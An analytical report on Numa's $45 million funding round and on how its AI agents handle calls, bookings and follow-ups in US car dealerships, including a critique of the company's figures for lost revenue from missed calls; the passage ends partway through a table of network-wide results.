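# Numa's $45 million funding round and AI agents in car dealerships

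## What did Numa announce, and how does a car dealership work?

Numa is a software company in Oakland, California, that sells AI agents to car dealerships. An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions in other systems, such as booking an appointment, as well as producing text or speech. Numa's agents answer a dealership's calls and texts, book repair visits, follow up with people who have asked about a car, and fill in some of the paperwork. On 16 November 2026, the company announced that it had raised another $45 million in a Series C venture capital round.

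Startups that spend more than they earn usually cover the gap by selling new shares to venture capital firms in a series of rounds, starting with a small seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. A company that reaches Series C normally has paying customers and wants money to grow faster. According to Popa's (2026) report for The Next Web, *Numa raises $45M to put AI agents to work in car dealerships*, chief executive Tasso Roumeliotis said Numa will spend the money on more engineers.

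Blue Cloud Ventures, a venture capital firm, led the round. *AI startup Numa raises $45 million to help car dealerships* (Grigera Naón, 2026), published in Fortune, lists the other investors as Threshold Ventures, Costanoa Ventures, Touring Capital, Google's AI fund Gradient Ventures, the Japanese conglomerate Mitsui and the insurer Tokio Marine. *Numa Raises $45 Million in Series C Led by Blue Cloud Ventures* (Chaturvedi, 2026) instead lists the insurer's investing arm, Tokio Marine Future Fund, and omits Mitsui. Most of these firms already owned part of Numa. Blue Cloud and Tokio Marine appear to be new investors, since coverage of the earlier rounds doesn't mention them. All three reports put Numa's total funding to date at $96 million.

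The valuation is less certain. Grigera Naón, citing an unnamed source familiar with the company, reports that the round valued Numa at $500 million, including the new money. Popa writes that Numa itself disclosed neither its valuation nor its revenue. If the $500 million figure is right and all of the $45 million went into new shares, the investors in this round bought 9% of the company. Whether that was a sensible price depends mostly on Numa's revenue.

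### A customer's way through the store

Numa designs its software around the daily work of franchised dealerships, which sell new vehicles under agreements with carmakers. The United States had 16,990 of them in 2025, according to the National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA)'s *2025 Annual Financial Profile of America’s Franchised New-Car Dealerships*. The average store took in $76.6 million that year and employed 65 people. Among owners, 90.5% have five stores or fewer, and only 0.2% have more than fifty.

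Morningstar's *2025 US Auto Dealers Report* (2025) lists four main sources of income for these stores: new vehicles, used vehicles of any brand, parts and service, and commissions on finance and insurance. People in the trade divide the business into "variable operations", which covers new and used car sales, and "fixed operations", or fixed ops, which covers service, repair and parts.

Fixed operations brought in only 13.3% of the average dealership's sales dollars in 2025, but technicians and other service and parts employees made up 49% of dealership staff, according to NADA. The average store wrote 16,252 repair orders that year, or about 52 a day in a six-day week. Some were internal jobs on the store's own vehicles. Most of the rest began with a customer contacting the store, and Numa's dealership business started with handling those contacts.

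Suppose a woman's SUV starts to squeal when it brakes, and she calls the dealership. Her call may go straight to the service department or to the business development center (BDC), a team that answers and makes calls to book appointments. Whoever answers has to find out what is wrong with the car and offer a time when the workshop has room for it. If nobody answers, she leaves a voicemail or tries another garage.

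On the day, a service advisor meets her at the counter. The advisor receives the car, agrees the work with her and updates her on progress. Most customers never speak to anyone else in the service department. The advisor writes up a repair order (RO), a record of this visit that lists the work to be done and its price. The RO is stored in the dealer management system (DMS), the core software where staff do much of the day's typing and which also holds the store's records of parts, accounts and car deals.

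The car then goes into the workshop, where the customer can't see it. Someone has to dispatch the job, which means assigning it to a technician with the right skills and enough time. The average store has 16 technicians, including those in the body shop. The technician looks at the brakes and usually also does a multipoint inspection, a checklist covering things like tyres and fluids, which can reveal problems the customer didn't come in for, such as a leaking shock absorber. The technician tells the advisor, who prices the extra work, checks that the part is in stock, and then has to reach the customer for her approval. Until she replies, the technician can't start on the extra work, and the car may be occupying a bay that another job needs.

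Meanwhile, the customer may be calling the dealership to ask whether the car is ready, but the advisor who knows may well be at the counter with someone else. Calls like this make up a large part of a service department's phone traffic, which explains why Numa, a company that began with messages, could find so much to do in a repair shop.

When customers paid for their own repairs in 2025, the average bill for service and parts was $494 per repair order. The carmaker pays for repairs under warranty, at an average of $551, and the dealership has to document the fault and the repair in a claim. Roumeliotis, whose company sells software to dealerships, described warranty paperwork to Fortune as "a drudgery of a job that nobody wants to do". An advisor with customers waiting at the counter has an obvious reason to put it off.

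In the last step, carmakers survey customers about the visit and turn the answers into a customer satisfaction index (CSI), which they use to rate their dealerships. A store that sells several brands gets a score for each. Willis Auto Campus, a Numa customer with nine brands, compares each brand's service score with the national average, according to its chief operating officer in an April 2026 Numa announcement. The survey covers the customer's whole experience of the visit, so a customer who had to call four times to find out about a brake repair may give a low score even if the repair was done well.

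If the estimate is high enough, she may ask what the store would give her for the SUV. She is then a sales lead for variable operations, and her details go into customer relationship management (CRM) software, which records customers, their enquiries and the sales staff's follow-up. A salesperson is supposed to call her back, find out what she wants, value her old car as a trade-in and persuade her to come and see a car on the lot. If she buys, the finance office arranges the loan and offers her insurance, and the deal goes into the DMS. The average store sold 955 new vehicles in 2025, at an average price of $48,205, so one forgotten lead can cost it a much larger sale than one missed brake job. A car sale is also less certain, since many people who ask about a car never buy one.

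### From landline texts to car dealerships

Numa's four founders, Roumeliotis, Joel Grossman, Andy Ruff and Steven Ginn, had worked together at Location Labs, and none of them came from car sales. Roumeliotis built Location Labs on the spread of phones with GPS, and it let people follow one another's location. *Building AI that rearchitects car dealership operations*, on Numa's own website, says that Grossman ran sales and operations there, Ruff built a subscription service with more than 3 million paying users, and Ginn was vice president of engineering.

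The online security firm AVG bought Location Labs in 2014, though Grigera Naón dates the sale to 2015. AVG (2014) announced on 14 October 2014 that its shareholders had approved the purchase and that it expected the deal to close the next day. Numa gives the price as $220 million, which was the most AVG could have paid. Xconomy's *AVG Technologies Acquires Location Labs for $220,000,000* (2014) gives the terms as about $140 million at the start and up to about $80 million more over two years if the business met certain targets. These terms date from September 2014, so they don't show how much of the additional money AVG eventually paid.

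Roumeliotis then joined the venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson as an entrepreneur-in-residence, a post in which a founder looks for the next company to start. While he was there, former colleagues from Location Labs proposed building something together, which led to Number AI, often written NumberAI. Most accounts date the company to 2017. The exception is Global Venturing's *NumberAI calls in Gradient for series A* (2019), which gives 2016.

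The first product was for small businesses whose customers tried to text their landline numbers, and it had nothing to do with cars. Those texts had been going undelivered, so NumberAI routed them to an online inbox, where staff could reply from a phone or computer. The software could answer routine questions about opening hours and take food orders by itself, and it learned new answers from employees' replies. It could also offer callers a text conversation instead of voicemail, which is similar to what Numa now sells to service departments. Early customers included Homeroom, the Trappist and Concord CrossFit, according to VentureBeat's *NumberAI raises $10.5 million to add texting intelligence to business landlines*. Draper Fisher Jurvetson had invested $1.6 million of seed money by October 2017. Costanoa led the $10.5 million Series A, reported in January 2019, with Gradient and Draper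 Fisher Jurvetson also investing.

Some car dealerships took up the service, and Grigera Naón writes that the founders found problems there that went well beyond missed messages. Employees were juggling calls, paperwork and manual follow-ups while customers waited. The company dropped its other markets and renamed itself Numa, previously the name of its product. In October 2024, SiliconANGLE's *Numa raises $32M to develop AI tools for car dealerships* (2024) still gave the company's official name as NumberAI Inc.

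That article covered the $32 million Series B, which Numa announced on 1 October 2024. Touring Capital and Mitsui co-led the round. Mitsui is an unusual backer for a small software company because it already earned about $1.2 billion a year from its automotive and mobility businesses. Numa was not yet profitable but was reportedly close to breaking even on cash, so it was probably not raising money just to survive. It planned to spend the money largely on AI engineers, and Roumeliotis gave much the same purpose for the Series C two years later.

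In 2026 Numa also began buying other companies. The first was Ficus, an AI sales platform founded by Lucas Florence. Numa announced the purchase on 9 April in a release that Digital Dealer published as *Numa Triples Revenue, Surpasses 1,300 Dealerships, and Acquires Ficus* (2026). Numa had worked mainly in fixed operations until then, and Ficus took it into the sales department. The second was SocketTime, which Overby (2026) reported on 26 August in *Numa acquires fixed-ops software company*. SocketTime's software handles scheduling, the advisor's write-up, dispatch, technicians' time, inspections and "recon", the work of getting a used car ready for sale. Numa had been handling the phone calls of the woman with the squealing brakes, and it now also owned software for most of what happens to her car between those calls. Neither announcement gave a purchase price.

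### Store counts and funding totals

Numa has published a count of its dealerships every few months since the Series B, often with the total amount it has raised. Digital Dealer's *Numa Raises $32 million to Power the AI-Native Auto Dealership* (2024) gives the October 2024 figures. In January 2025, Numa (2025) reported more than 700 customers when it launched an agent that books appointments. That October, Numa (2025) said its platform was live in more than 1,000 dealerships when it joined the carmaker Stellantis's list of approved vendors for its dealers.

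| Date | Dealerships, US and Canada | Total raised to date | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | over 600 | $48 million | Digital Dealer |
| January 2025 | over 700 | $48 million | Numa |
| October 2025 | over 1,000 | not given | Numa |
| April 2026 | over 1,300 | $55 million | Digital Dealer |
| November 2026 | over 1,500 | $96 million | Grigera Naón |

All of the store counts come from Numa, including those published by others, and none comes with a definition of what a store must be using to count. The changes between counts are plausible. If all 1,500 stores were in the United States, they would make up just under 9% of the country's franchised dealerships, but some are in Canada, so the actual US share is lower.

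Numa's store count has also grown much more slowly than the revenue it reports. The count rose by about half between October 2025 and November 2026. Numa says its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions, tripled over roughly the same period. If both are true, the average store would have to be paying about twice what it paid a year earlier, unless Ficus and SocketTime brought in many subscriptions of their own. Dealerships may well be buying more of Numa's agents as it releases them, but outsiders can't confirm this without the underlying figures.

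The funding totals don't add up. If Numa had raised $55 million by April 2026, another $45 million should have brought the total to $100 million, but the November total is $96 million. Adding $45 million to the October 2024 total of $48 million gives $93 million, which is too low. The four rounds on record, from the seed money to the Series C, add up to $89.1 million. Numa may have borrowed a few million dollars from investors between the two big rounds and later converted the loan into Series C shares, in which case both the $55 million and the $45 million would include the same money. That is a guess, and neither Grigera Naón nor Popa addresses it.

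## What do Numa's agents do, step by step?

Suppose the woman with the squealing brakes calls the dealership again, and this time an AI agent answers. Numa has described how its software handles a call like hers in a series of guides and product pages, nearly all written to sell the software. The main steps are the same throughout, but the details often differ, including whether the agent will tell a caller that her car is ready.

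### A service call from ring to transcript

A call must first reach the software. Hodges explains in *A 2026 Guide on Voice AI for Car Dealerships*, on Numa's website, that voice agents generally sit in front of a store's phone system. The store either forwards its number to the vendor or connects through a SIP trunk, a phone line that runs over the internet. The agent answers and passes the call back to the store if a person needs to take it. Numa says in a Q&A on SourceForge, a software directory, that it works with a store's existing phone system.

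Numa's accounts of how long a caller will wait don't match. Shang writes in *What Dealers Get Wrong About Numa* that the software answers in under two seconds, from the first ring. Numa's *One system runs the GM store*, a page for General Motors dealers, says it picks up after three rings, and Numa's *Built for how Ford dealers operate* says it picks up after "a few rings" if the staff can't. American phones ring about once every six seconds, so three rings take far longer than two seconds. Perhaps stores can choose to let their own phones ring first, and the two seconds start when the call reaches Numa.

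Shang writes in *Numa Dealership Integrations* that the software identifies callers before answering, presumably by matching the phone number to a customer record in the DMS. If it finds a match, the agent already has the caller's name, vehicle history and any open repair order when the conversation starts. A new customer has no record, so the agent has to ask for those details.

Suppose a customer calls to say her brakes are squealing. In most voice agents, a speech recognition model turns her speech into text, a language model works out a reply, and a speech synthesis model reads it aloud. Some newer systems use a single model that takes in and produces audio directly. In both designs, the model usually writes a structured request, such as a search for open slots on Thursday, and ordinary code runs it in the dealership's software and gives the model the result. Numa hasn't published which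 design it uses.

The agent has to work out from her description what kind of appointment to look for. According to Hamilton's *How Automated Service Scheduling Systems actually Function at a Dealership*, this means the length of the slot, the type of bay and the certification the technician needs. An oil change and a transmission repair can't go into the same slot. The agent may need to ask a follow-up question, such as Schirmer's example in *Why Fixed Ops Teams Are Using AI Appointments for Service* of whether a noise comes when the driver turns or brakes. Hodges would leave a real diagnosis to a person.

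The DMS supplies her service history, her mileage and any repairs she turned down earlier. The open slot usually comes from a scheduler, which may be a separate program, although Hamilton writes as if the calendar were always in the DMS. Shang lists connections to Xtime, DealerFX and Tekion, and Numa has its own scheduler for stores without one. Through Xtime, the agent can also arrange a loaner car or a shuttle. Gregorius (2026), in *Numa vs The typical Voice AI*, adds that the agent follows the scheduler's rules on capacity and how much work each advisor can take. If the store has set this up, the agent offers a returning customer her usual advisor first. Numa acknowledges in *Best Appointment Scheduling Software for Car Dealerships* that schedulers built into a DMS integrate more deeply in some configurations, particularly for complex service menus.

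Numa needs separate connections to read a store's records and to book appointments. It had connected to Tekion's DMS by January 2025, when it launched the Appointment Agent, the product that makes the bookings. But Numa (2026) announced the connection between that agent and Tekion only in March 2026. So Numa's advertised coverage of 90% of the DMS market doesn't mean that 90% of dealerships could use it to book appointments.

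The agent offers times, the woman picks one, and the software writes the appointment back to the system where her advisor will see it. Schirmer calls writing back the most important technical difference between products, because software that can only read the calendar leaves an employee to confirm every booking. The agent then tells her the time and texts her a confirmation. She gets one reminder a day or two before the visit and another that morning, and if she doesn't come, Numa texts her the same day to rebook. Numa distinguishes AI that interprets unscripted conversation from fixed rules that run when something happens, and rules are enough to send these later messages.

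Finally, the software saves the recording, the transcript and a summary in the store's CRM, sometimes with a suggested next step. If she had texted instead of calling, the booking would have followed the same steps and, according to Hamilton, taken two or three messages.

### Handoffs, and what Numa hasn't disclosed

According to Numa's answers on SourceForge, the agent hands off a call to an employee when the request is outside its scope or the caller sounds frustrated. Schirmer says it also hands off complicated warranty questions and requests for an advisor who is away that week. The employee is supposed to get the customer's record, a summary of the call and a note of anything the agent has already done, so that the customer doesn't have to explain the problem again.

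Hamilton acknowledges that handoffs can go badly. In an outside test of dealership phone service, calls that an AI transferred midway scored well below calls that an AI or a person handled alone. Numa also has a financial reason to avoid handoffs. When it launched the Appointment Agent, dealers paid only for appointments that the AI booked in full. This protects dealers from paying for failed calls, but it also rewards Numa for keeping callers with the AI when they would rather talk to a person. It would be useful to know how often the agent hands calls over. Hodges estimates that well-configured voice agents across the industry resolve 60–80% of calls without staff, but that estimate isn't specific to Numa.

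Numa hasn't disclosed which speech and language models it uses, how often they misunderstand callers or make a wrong booking, or how long callers wait for each reply. The two-second figure covers only picking up the phone. The delay between turns matters more once the call has started, because every lookup in another system can lengthen it, and callers who hear silence tend to start talking again. Numa says on SourceForge that it trained its voice AI on real service conversations, which could mean it built its own model or adapted another company's.

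### Operator and the question "is my car ready?"

Operator, Numa's receptionist agent, uses what the caller says first to decide where the call should go, based on the store's list of departments, employees and opening hours. In the examples in Numa's *Operator*, the agent itself tells a caller when the store closes on Saturday, and it sends a caller with a question about an invoice charge to the person who handles invoices. If that person doesn't pick up, the agent returns to the caller instead of sending them to voicemail, and in stores with Numa's shared inbox it leaves a recording and transcript there.

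Numa puts Operator's "routing precision" at 95% but doesn't define the term. If it means the share of calls that reach the right person, about one call in twenty goes to the wrong place. It is also unclear which calls Operator takes. According to the GM page, every call goes to Operator first, while according to the Ford page, Operator picks up when the team can't. Under the first arrangement, a customer can't reach her advisor without going through the software.

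The bigger disagreement is over whether the agents can tell callers if their car is ready. Numa's home page, *The AI Operating System for Car Dealerships*, says its voice AI can tell a customer that her car is waiting on a part and will be ready on Thursday. *A 2026 Guide on AI Customer Operations Software for Dealerships*, by Numa co-founder Ruff, names Operator as the agent that answers such questions from the DMS. But Numa's own page for Operator says that "status lives with the advisor" and that the agent transfers the call.

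The home page and the Operator page both give Numa's latest count of more than 1,500 dealerships, so neither is likely to describe a much older version. Operator may only route calls while another Numa agent gives the status, or stores may be able to choose. A third possibility appears on the Ford page, where a customer asks by text and gets an answer from the DMS in the same thread. A dealer could find out in a demonstration by calling about a car that is in the workshop.

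The answer matters because so many callers ask this question. Shang quotes an unnamed dealer who says it accounts for three quarters of the store's calls between 2 and 5 p.m. If Operator sends all of these calls to the advisor, the store has automated its receptionist's work, but the advisor still has to take them. An agent that answers from the DMS frees the advisor, but Ruff warns that customers will get wrong information if technicians don't update a job's status as they work.

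Numa's software also tries to prevent the calls by texting the customer when the car arrives, when the technician finds the fault, when a part is on order and when the car is ready. A change in the repair order triggers each text, so these texts also depend on someone having recorded the change.

### The shared inbox and the search for unhappy customers

Ruff, Hodges and Schirmer write that Numa was built around voice from the start, but Shang writes that the first version was built around text messages, which fits the company's history. The text-messaging business continues in the Smart Inbox, a shared list of a store's calls, texts, chats and voicemails. Before a store had a shared inbox, its advisors might have texted customers from their personal phones, and the store lost those conversations when an advisor left.

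Numa added its voice agents to the inbox in December 2025. According to destinationCRM's *Numa Launches Smart Inbox* (2025), each conversation appears with the customer's earlier messages, repair orders, appointments and staff notes. The software uses these to work out why the customer is getting in touch, and it can assign a follow-up to an advisor, the BDC or the parts department. Staff can reply from the workshop floor on their phones. Many handoffs also end up in the inbox, because an employee who takes over a conversation can read there what the customer asked for and what the agent did.

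LiveCSI, launched in January 2026, checks the same conversations for slow replies, a frustrated tone and unresolved problems while the customer is still in the shop or texting. Carmakers' satisfaction surveys, by contrast, reach a dealership 30 to 60 days after the visit, according to Car Dealership Guy's *Numa launches LiveCSI to help dealers monitor customer satisfaction in real time* (2026). Numa calls a conversation that suggests an unhappy customer a "heat case". One example in its marketing is a customer who has called three times without getting an answer.

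The software alerts a manager, and a person then has to fix the problem. Ginn writes in *Real-Time Customer Sentiment Monitoring for Car Dealerships* that the alert goes to the service manager before the customer leaves. In the Ford page's example, it goes to the general manager at 2:50 p.m., while the truck is still on the lift, and reminders then go up the management chain until the service director takes the case. Gregorius adds that the alert includes recommended actions. This division of labour is sensible, because an angry customer with a delayed truck probably wants someone who can offer a loaner or take money off the bill.

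LiveCSI estimates satisfaction from the conversations that pass through Numa and, despite its name, doesn't measure CSI itself. It may miss a customer who complains at the counter or sits angry but silent in the waiting room. The Ford page lists 254,140 scored "engagements" in 90 days across more than 170 stores. That is at most about 19 per store per working day, compared with 52 repair orders a day at the average US dealership. Numa doesn't define an engagement, and one may cover several calls and texts, but LiveCSI probably doesn't score every visit.

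### Declined repairs and help for advisors

If the woman agrees to new brake pads but turns down a coolant flush, her advisor marks the flush as declined. Opportunities, Numa's product for outbound messages, uses that mark as its input. Numa's *Automated Outbound Campaigns for Car Dealerships* describes a message within 48 hours that names the repair and offers a way to book it. Hamilton and Shang describe messages after 60 and 90 days instead. These messages could all belong to one sequence, but none of the three sources describes one. Replies that need a person go to an employee. Greco, in *The Declined Service Follow-Up Gap*, writes that the software tracks each case until the repair order closes.

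Opportunities also covers recalls, overdue maintenance and leads that never resulted in a booking, and it can call as well as text. A declined flush is an easy case because the DMS already holds the customer, the vehicle and the job, so the main task is remembering to ask. But Opportunities can follow up only if the advisor offered the flush and marked it as declined.

Numa's tools for advisors leave more of the work to the employee. The Service Advisor Agent drafts a reply to a customer, and the advisor can approve it in one click. Because the advisor reviews every message before it is sent, careful reading can stop a bad draft from doing harm, but an advisor with eighteen open repair orders may not always read carefully.

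Another tool, RO Sell the Job, compares an open repair order with the vehicle's history and the manufacturer's maintenance schedule. It then suggests further work to the advisor, along with lines for persuading the customer to buy it. In January 2026 Numa connected the advisor tools to UVeye, whose automated systems inspect vehicles for damage and wear. Numa (2026) set a goal of turning 100% of what UVeye detects into approved repairs. No store will reach 100%, since customers can say no, and Numa has no obvious reason to make a tool built for that goal suggest that a repair can wait.

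The Call Intelligence Agent records, transcribes and summarizes conversations between customers and staff. It also scores the employee and offers tips for next time. Managers see the scores and decide what to do about them. Numa's launch announcement doesn't give the scoring criteria, so it's unclear whether employees score higher for solving the customer's problem or for selling additional services.

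Warranty paperwork is the task described in the least detail. Grigera Naón reports that Numa's platform handles the routine part of it, and Roumeliotis told her that people do the job poorly and an AI could do it instantly. But Numa's home page and its pages for Ford and GM dealers don't list a product for filling in claims. The Ford and GM pages mention warranties only as a reason to contact a customer. The software would presumably use the repair order and the technician's notes to draft a claim to the carmaker. Numa hasn't explained which forms the software can complete or who checks them before the dealership sends them.

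### Searching the lot

Numa for Sales, which followed the purchase of Ficus, answers calls from people who want to buy a car. According to Popa, it has access to the trim and mileage of each car in stock and can offer an alternative if the one a buyer asks for has already been sold. Trim is the version of a model, which determines features such as the seats and sound system. A buyer who asks for a particular SUV may accept a different trim with fewer miles, so the agent needs to do more than look up a single stock number.

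The GM page describes a call at 7:42 p.m., after the sales staff have gone home. The agent values the caller's old car, notes her budget, offers two similar SUVs from the lot and books a test drive for 10:30 the next morning. It then sends the lead to the store's CRM in ADF, a standard format for car sales leads. So a salesperson usually takes over after the call, reads the record and gets the car ready. If the caller wants to speak to a person straight away, who that is depends on the store's rules.

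Some of Numa's guides advise against this use. Hodges lists trade-in and purchase conversations among the calls where voice AI "doesn't belong", and Ruff assigns vehicle selection and trade-in negotiation to sales staff. Both guides are from 2026, the year Numa moved into sales. The product could still follow this advice if the agent only collected the details and a salesperson did the bargaining. That fits the Ford page, where the agent "captures" the trade-in, better than the GM page, where it values one. A caller who hears a figure for her car may well treat it as an offer, and Numa doesn't explain where the figure comes from.

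### SocketTime and the "AI COO"

The agents described so far mostly handle communication between customers and staff, and they get their information about the repair from what someone has typed into the DMS. SocketTime, which Numa bought in August 2026, makes software for the repair work. Similar tools already exist. Solera's *Service Suite*, for example, lets an advisor use a tablet beside the car to check it in, create the repair order and send the job to a technician, who records the inspection with photos and price estimates.

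Owning such tools could fix several weaknesses in Numa's agents. When the woman asks about her car, the agent could see that the technician started on her brakes at 9:15, even if nobody had updated the DMS. When she books, it could check which technicians are free. If the inspection found a leaking shock absorber, the software could send her the photo and the price at once, so the car wouldn't sit in a bay while the advisor tried to reach her. When the deal was announced, Overby reported that Numa planned to connect its agents to inspections, approvals, parts and technicians' work, but gave no date for a combined product. SocketTime's founder, Craig Misak, said AI would transform fixed operations only if it was connected to the shop's real workflow.

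"In two years, every general manager will have an AI COO," Roumeliotis told reporters when Numa announced the Series C. A chief operating officer (COO) runs a company's daily business, and in a dealership much of that job falls to the general manager. Today, Numa mostly gives managers information. Its dashboard for dealer groups shows each store's answer rate, response times, satisfaction signals and open conversations on one screen. The agents book individual customers in, text them or pass them to someone else, but they don't decide how many technicians to hire or which of two customers gets the last free bay.

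The dispatch tools from SocketTime bring Numa closer to decisions of that kind, but also change what it is asking dealers to buy. Roumeliotis said in Car Dealership Guy's *AI platform Numa expands to variable ops with Ficus acquisition* that Numa fits alongside the systems dealers already use, but suggested in an essay for Digital Dealer that the DMS may lose its central place in a store's daily operations. Ruff's guide warns buyers that a platform claiming to be their CRM, DMS, phone system and AI all at once is almost certainly mediocre at everything. Numa isn't claiming that yet, though it now owns a scheduler, dispatch software and inspection tools as well as its agents.

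Whether the prediction comes true by November 2028 depends a lot on what counts as a COO. Software that reviews the day's calls and repair orders, flags problems for the manager and drafts fixes would be a modest step from what Numa already sells, and many managers could have it by then. Numa is in fewer than one in ten American franchised dealerships, though, so "every" is still a stretch unless its competitors supply the rest. Software that runs the dealership is much further off. It would need a reliable record of what happens at the counter and in the workshop, much of which still goes unrecorded, and an owner willing to let it overrule the staff.

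## How much do missed calls cost dealerships, and does the software win the business back?

A dealer considering Numa's agents needs to know how much profit the store loses to missed calls and how much of it the software would recover. Numa has published estimates of both. The estimate of lost profit has grown as it has been repeated, and the estimate of recovered profit depends on what the callers would have done without the software.

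### From 158 missed calls to $1.17 million

In August 2026 FordDirect, a joint venture between Ford and its dealers, chose Numa as an AI vendor. In the announcement, Numa said the average dealership loses $1.17 million a year to missed service calls. The announcement has a footnote number after that figure but no footnote. The same figure appears in a study of service departments that Numa released in December 2024, but there it is the loss for a store that does much worse than average.

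CBT News' *Numa’s 2024 insights reveal $1.17M in lost revenue from missed service calls* gives the details. The average service department missed 158 appointment calls a month. A department at the 75th percentile, meaning one that misses more calls than three quarters of the others, missed 216. Numa multiplied these by $450, its figure for the average repair order:

- 158 calls × $450 × 12 months = $853,200 a year
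- 216 calls × $450 × 12 months = $1,166,400 a year

So the average loss in Numa's own study was about $853,000, and the August 2026 figure is 37% higher.

The two numbers were gradually confused. Digital Dealer's *Numa Releases 2024 Industry Trends in Auto Service & Repair* (2024) still distinguished between them. In *Stop Losing Millions a Year*, on Numa's blog, Simonds wrote that departments "on average" miss "up to 216 appointments", which mixes an average with a maximum. A quarter of the stores miss at least 216, so the figure is neither. By January 2025 Numa was writing that dealerships can miss up to 216 appointments, treating missed calls as missed appointments. Digital Dealer's *NADA 2025* (2025) then credited the figure to "a recent report" without mentioning that the report was Numa's. Numa still uses the lower figure too. Roumeliotis gave the average as 158 calls in Numa's March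 2026 announcement about Tekion, and Numa's page for GM dealers puts the average loss at "$850K+".

The lower figure is also open to question because, Simonds writes, the data came from nearly 600 dealerships that already used Numa. Stores that miss a lot of calls have the most reason to buy software that answers them, so these stores may have missed more calls than average before they signed up.

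The study also measured lost calls at stores that already had software for catching them, which is odd. According to the study, AI handled about 16,500 calls a year per dealer. The 158 missed appointment calls a month come to 1,896 a year, or 11% of that total. A few weeks later, Numa announced that its platform had answered over 20 million calls and "rescued" more than 2.2 million service appointments, which is also 11%. Numa doesn't define "missed" or "rescued", but the matching percentages suggest that both refer to appointment calls that the staff missed and the software then picked up. If so, Numa counted these calls as losses in December and as savings in January. It also seems to have priced them the same way, because the $1 billion it said it had saved dealers works out to about $455 per rescued appointment.

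### Checking the loss against the industry's figures

Numa's estimate treats every missed appointment call as a lost repair order. This is right only if each call came from a different customer who would have booked and shown up, and who didn't call again or go to the dealership anyway.

The average franchised dealership had $9.69 million of service and parts sales in 2025, according to NADA, so a loss of $853,000 would be about 9% of that. But the total includes parts sold to other garages and work on the store's own used cars, which don't depend on answering customers' calls. Customer-paid mechanical repairs came to about $3.3 million per store. Numa's average figure of $853,000 would be 26% of that, and $1.17 million would be 36%. Adding warranty repairs brings the shares down to 17% and 23%. Either loss would be very large for an average store, though perhaps not for a badly run one.

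Numa's price of $450 per repair order is less of a problem than other parts of its estimate. It is lower than NADA's average for customer-paid repairs, $494. Cox Automotive's *2026 Fixed Ops and Ownership Study* (2026) uses $615 for dealers on Xtime, its scheduling software, but also gives $261 as the average amount that customers spent at a dealership. The 158 calls are worth about $495,000 a year at $261 and $1.17 million at $615. Numa could therefore defend its August claim with the higher price, but the claim more likely came from the 216 calls in its own study.

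Figures on unanswered calls mostly come from companies that sell a remedy. Ruff writes that 15–25% of service calls go unanswered during peak hours at most dealer groups. Impel, which sells a competing voice agent, says the average dealership gets more than 500 service calls a month. If that is about right, 158 missed appointment calls would be nearly a third of all service calls, before counting missed calls about other things. Reynolds and Reynolds, a DMS company, cites a Velaro study in which nearly 60% of callers wouldn't hold for more than a minute, and adds that most of those people never call back. That gives some support to Numa's assumption, though waiting on hold is different from getting no answer.

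Cox surveyed 500 people who run service operations at franchised dealerships and 2,502 consumers who had taken a car in for service within a year. The published results don't include a count of missed calls. They show that dealerships' share of all service visits fell from 33% in 2018 to 29% in 2025, which Cox blames on a belief that dealers charge more. Customers actually spent slightly more at general repair shops, an average of $275, than at dealerships. Answering the phone faster won't reach drivers who never call because they expect a high price.

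### Numa's return-on-investment example

In an example from Ruff's buyer's guide for dealers, a medium-sized store gets 400 service calls a week and misses 20% of them, or 80. The software turns 30% of those into confirmed appointments, or 24. At $380 per repair order, the appointments bring in $9,120 a week "before costs", or about $474,000 a year.

The arithmetic is right, but the 30% is the most questionable number, because many of the 80 callers only want to know if their car is ready. If this store misses as many appointment calls as Numa's average store, it misses about 36 a week, and the software would have to book two thirds of them to reach 30%.

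In Numa's *Team Gillman uses AI agents to increase revenue*, Marla Cardenas, marketing director of a seven-store Houston group that uses Numa, reports that 1,203 customers were due a return call. Numa's software reached 662 of them, and the group made 190 appointments. That is 29% of the people it reached, close to Ruff's figure, but only 16% of those due a call. At the 16% rate, Ruff's example would produce about 13 appointments instead of 24.

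Some of these customers would have come in anyway. Cardenas mentions people who hung up and then drove to the store, and walk-ins make up 45–50% of traffic at the group's Honda locations. The software may have turned some would-be walk-ins into appointments, which helps with planning the day but doesn't bring in extra customers. Neither Ruff nor Cardenas estimates how many of the appointments came from people who would have walked in.

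Ruff's example doesn't account for no-shows. AutoAlert's *How to Reduce No-Shows at Your Dealership* says customers miss about 20% of booked service appointments, a figure it credits to Numa. Solera's *Missed Appointments Are Costing You Money* (2025) also gives 20%, citing unnamed "industry data". Numa's reminder texts may lower the rate.

A workshop may also lack room for the extra work. In Cox's survey, 51% of the dealers who rated themselves more efficient and more profitable said they used at least 90% of their service bay capacity, as did 38% of the others. At a store that full, a new appointment may only push another customer to a later day or to another garage. If about four stores in ten are that full, and half of their additional bookings displace other work, the average store loses another 20% of the gain.

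Finally, the $380 is revenue, and the store has to pay for the parts and the technician out of it. McKinsey's *Optimizing dealer profitability with a service center tune-up* puts service department margins at 45–55%, so about half is left.

| Per week | With Ruff's 30% | With Team Gillman's 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed calls | 80 | 80 |
| Appointments the software books | 24 | 12.6 |
| After removing half who would have come anyway | 12 | 6.3 |
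| After 20% no-shows | 9.6 | 5.1 |
| After 20% for full workshops | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Revenue at $380 each | $2,918 | $1,536 |
| Gross profit at 50% | $1,459 | $768 |

The result is 8–16% of Ruff's $9,120. The corrections for full workshops and for the half of callers who would have come anyway are rough assumptions, so a dealer should replace them with the store's own numbers.

Other factors would raise these estimates. Using NADA's figure of $494 per repair order would increase both results by 30%. Ruff also counts the time advisors save and the appointments booked after closing, which he says come close to covering the software's cost by themselves. The dealership may also lose a customer's future repairs. Cox estimates that a customer who leaves for good would have spent $12,398 on service, based on 2.4 visits a year over 8.4 years at $615 a visit. This figure is also revenue, and it assumes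 the customer would have brought every job to the dealership, but even a tenth of that is more than the $380 from one repair.

The software can probably pay for itself even on the lower estimate. At $768 a week, the store gains about $3,300 a month, while one customer's figures from 2024 imply that it paid Numa about $1,720 a month. At that price, the store would break even if roughly three quarters of the recovered customers would have come in anyway. The purchase can therefore make sense at far less than $9,120 a week, but it depends heavily on the share of customers who would have come in anyway, which nobody seems to have measured.

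### Response times, booking rates and "heat cases"

Numa also publishes results for its whole network of stores. They vary from one announcement to the next, and most come without a definition.

| Measure | Claim | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | 23 hours to 13 minutes | 2024, at the Series B | Pulse 2.0's *Numa* |
| Time to reply | 24 hours to 20 minutes | April 2026 | Digital Dealer |
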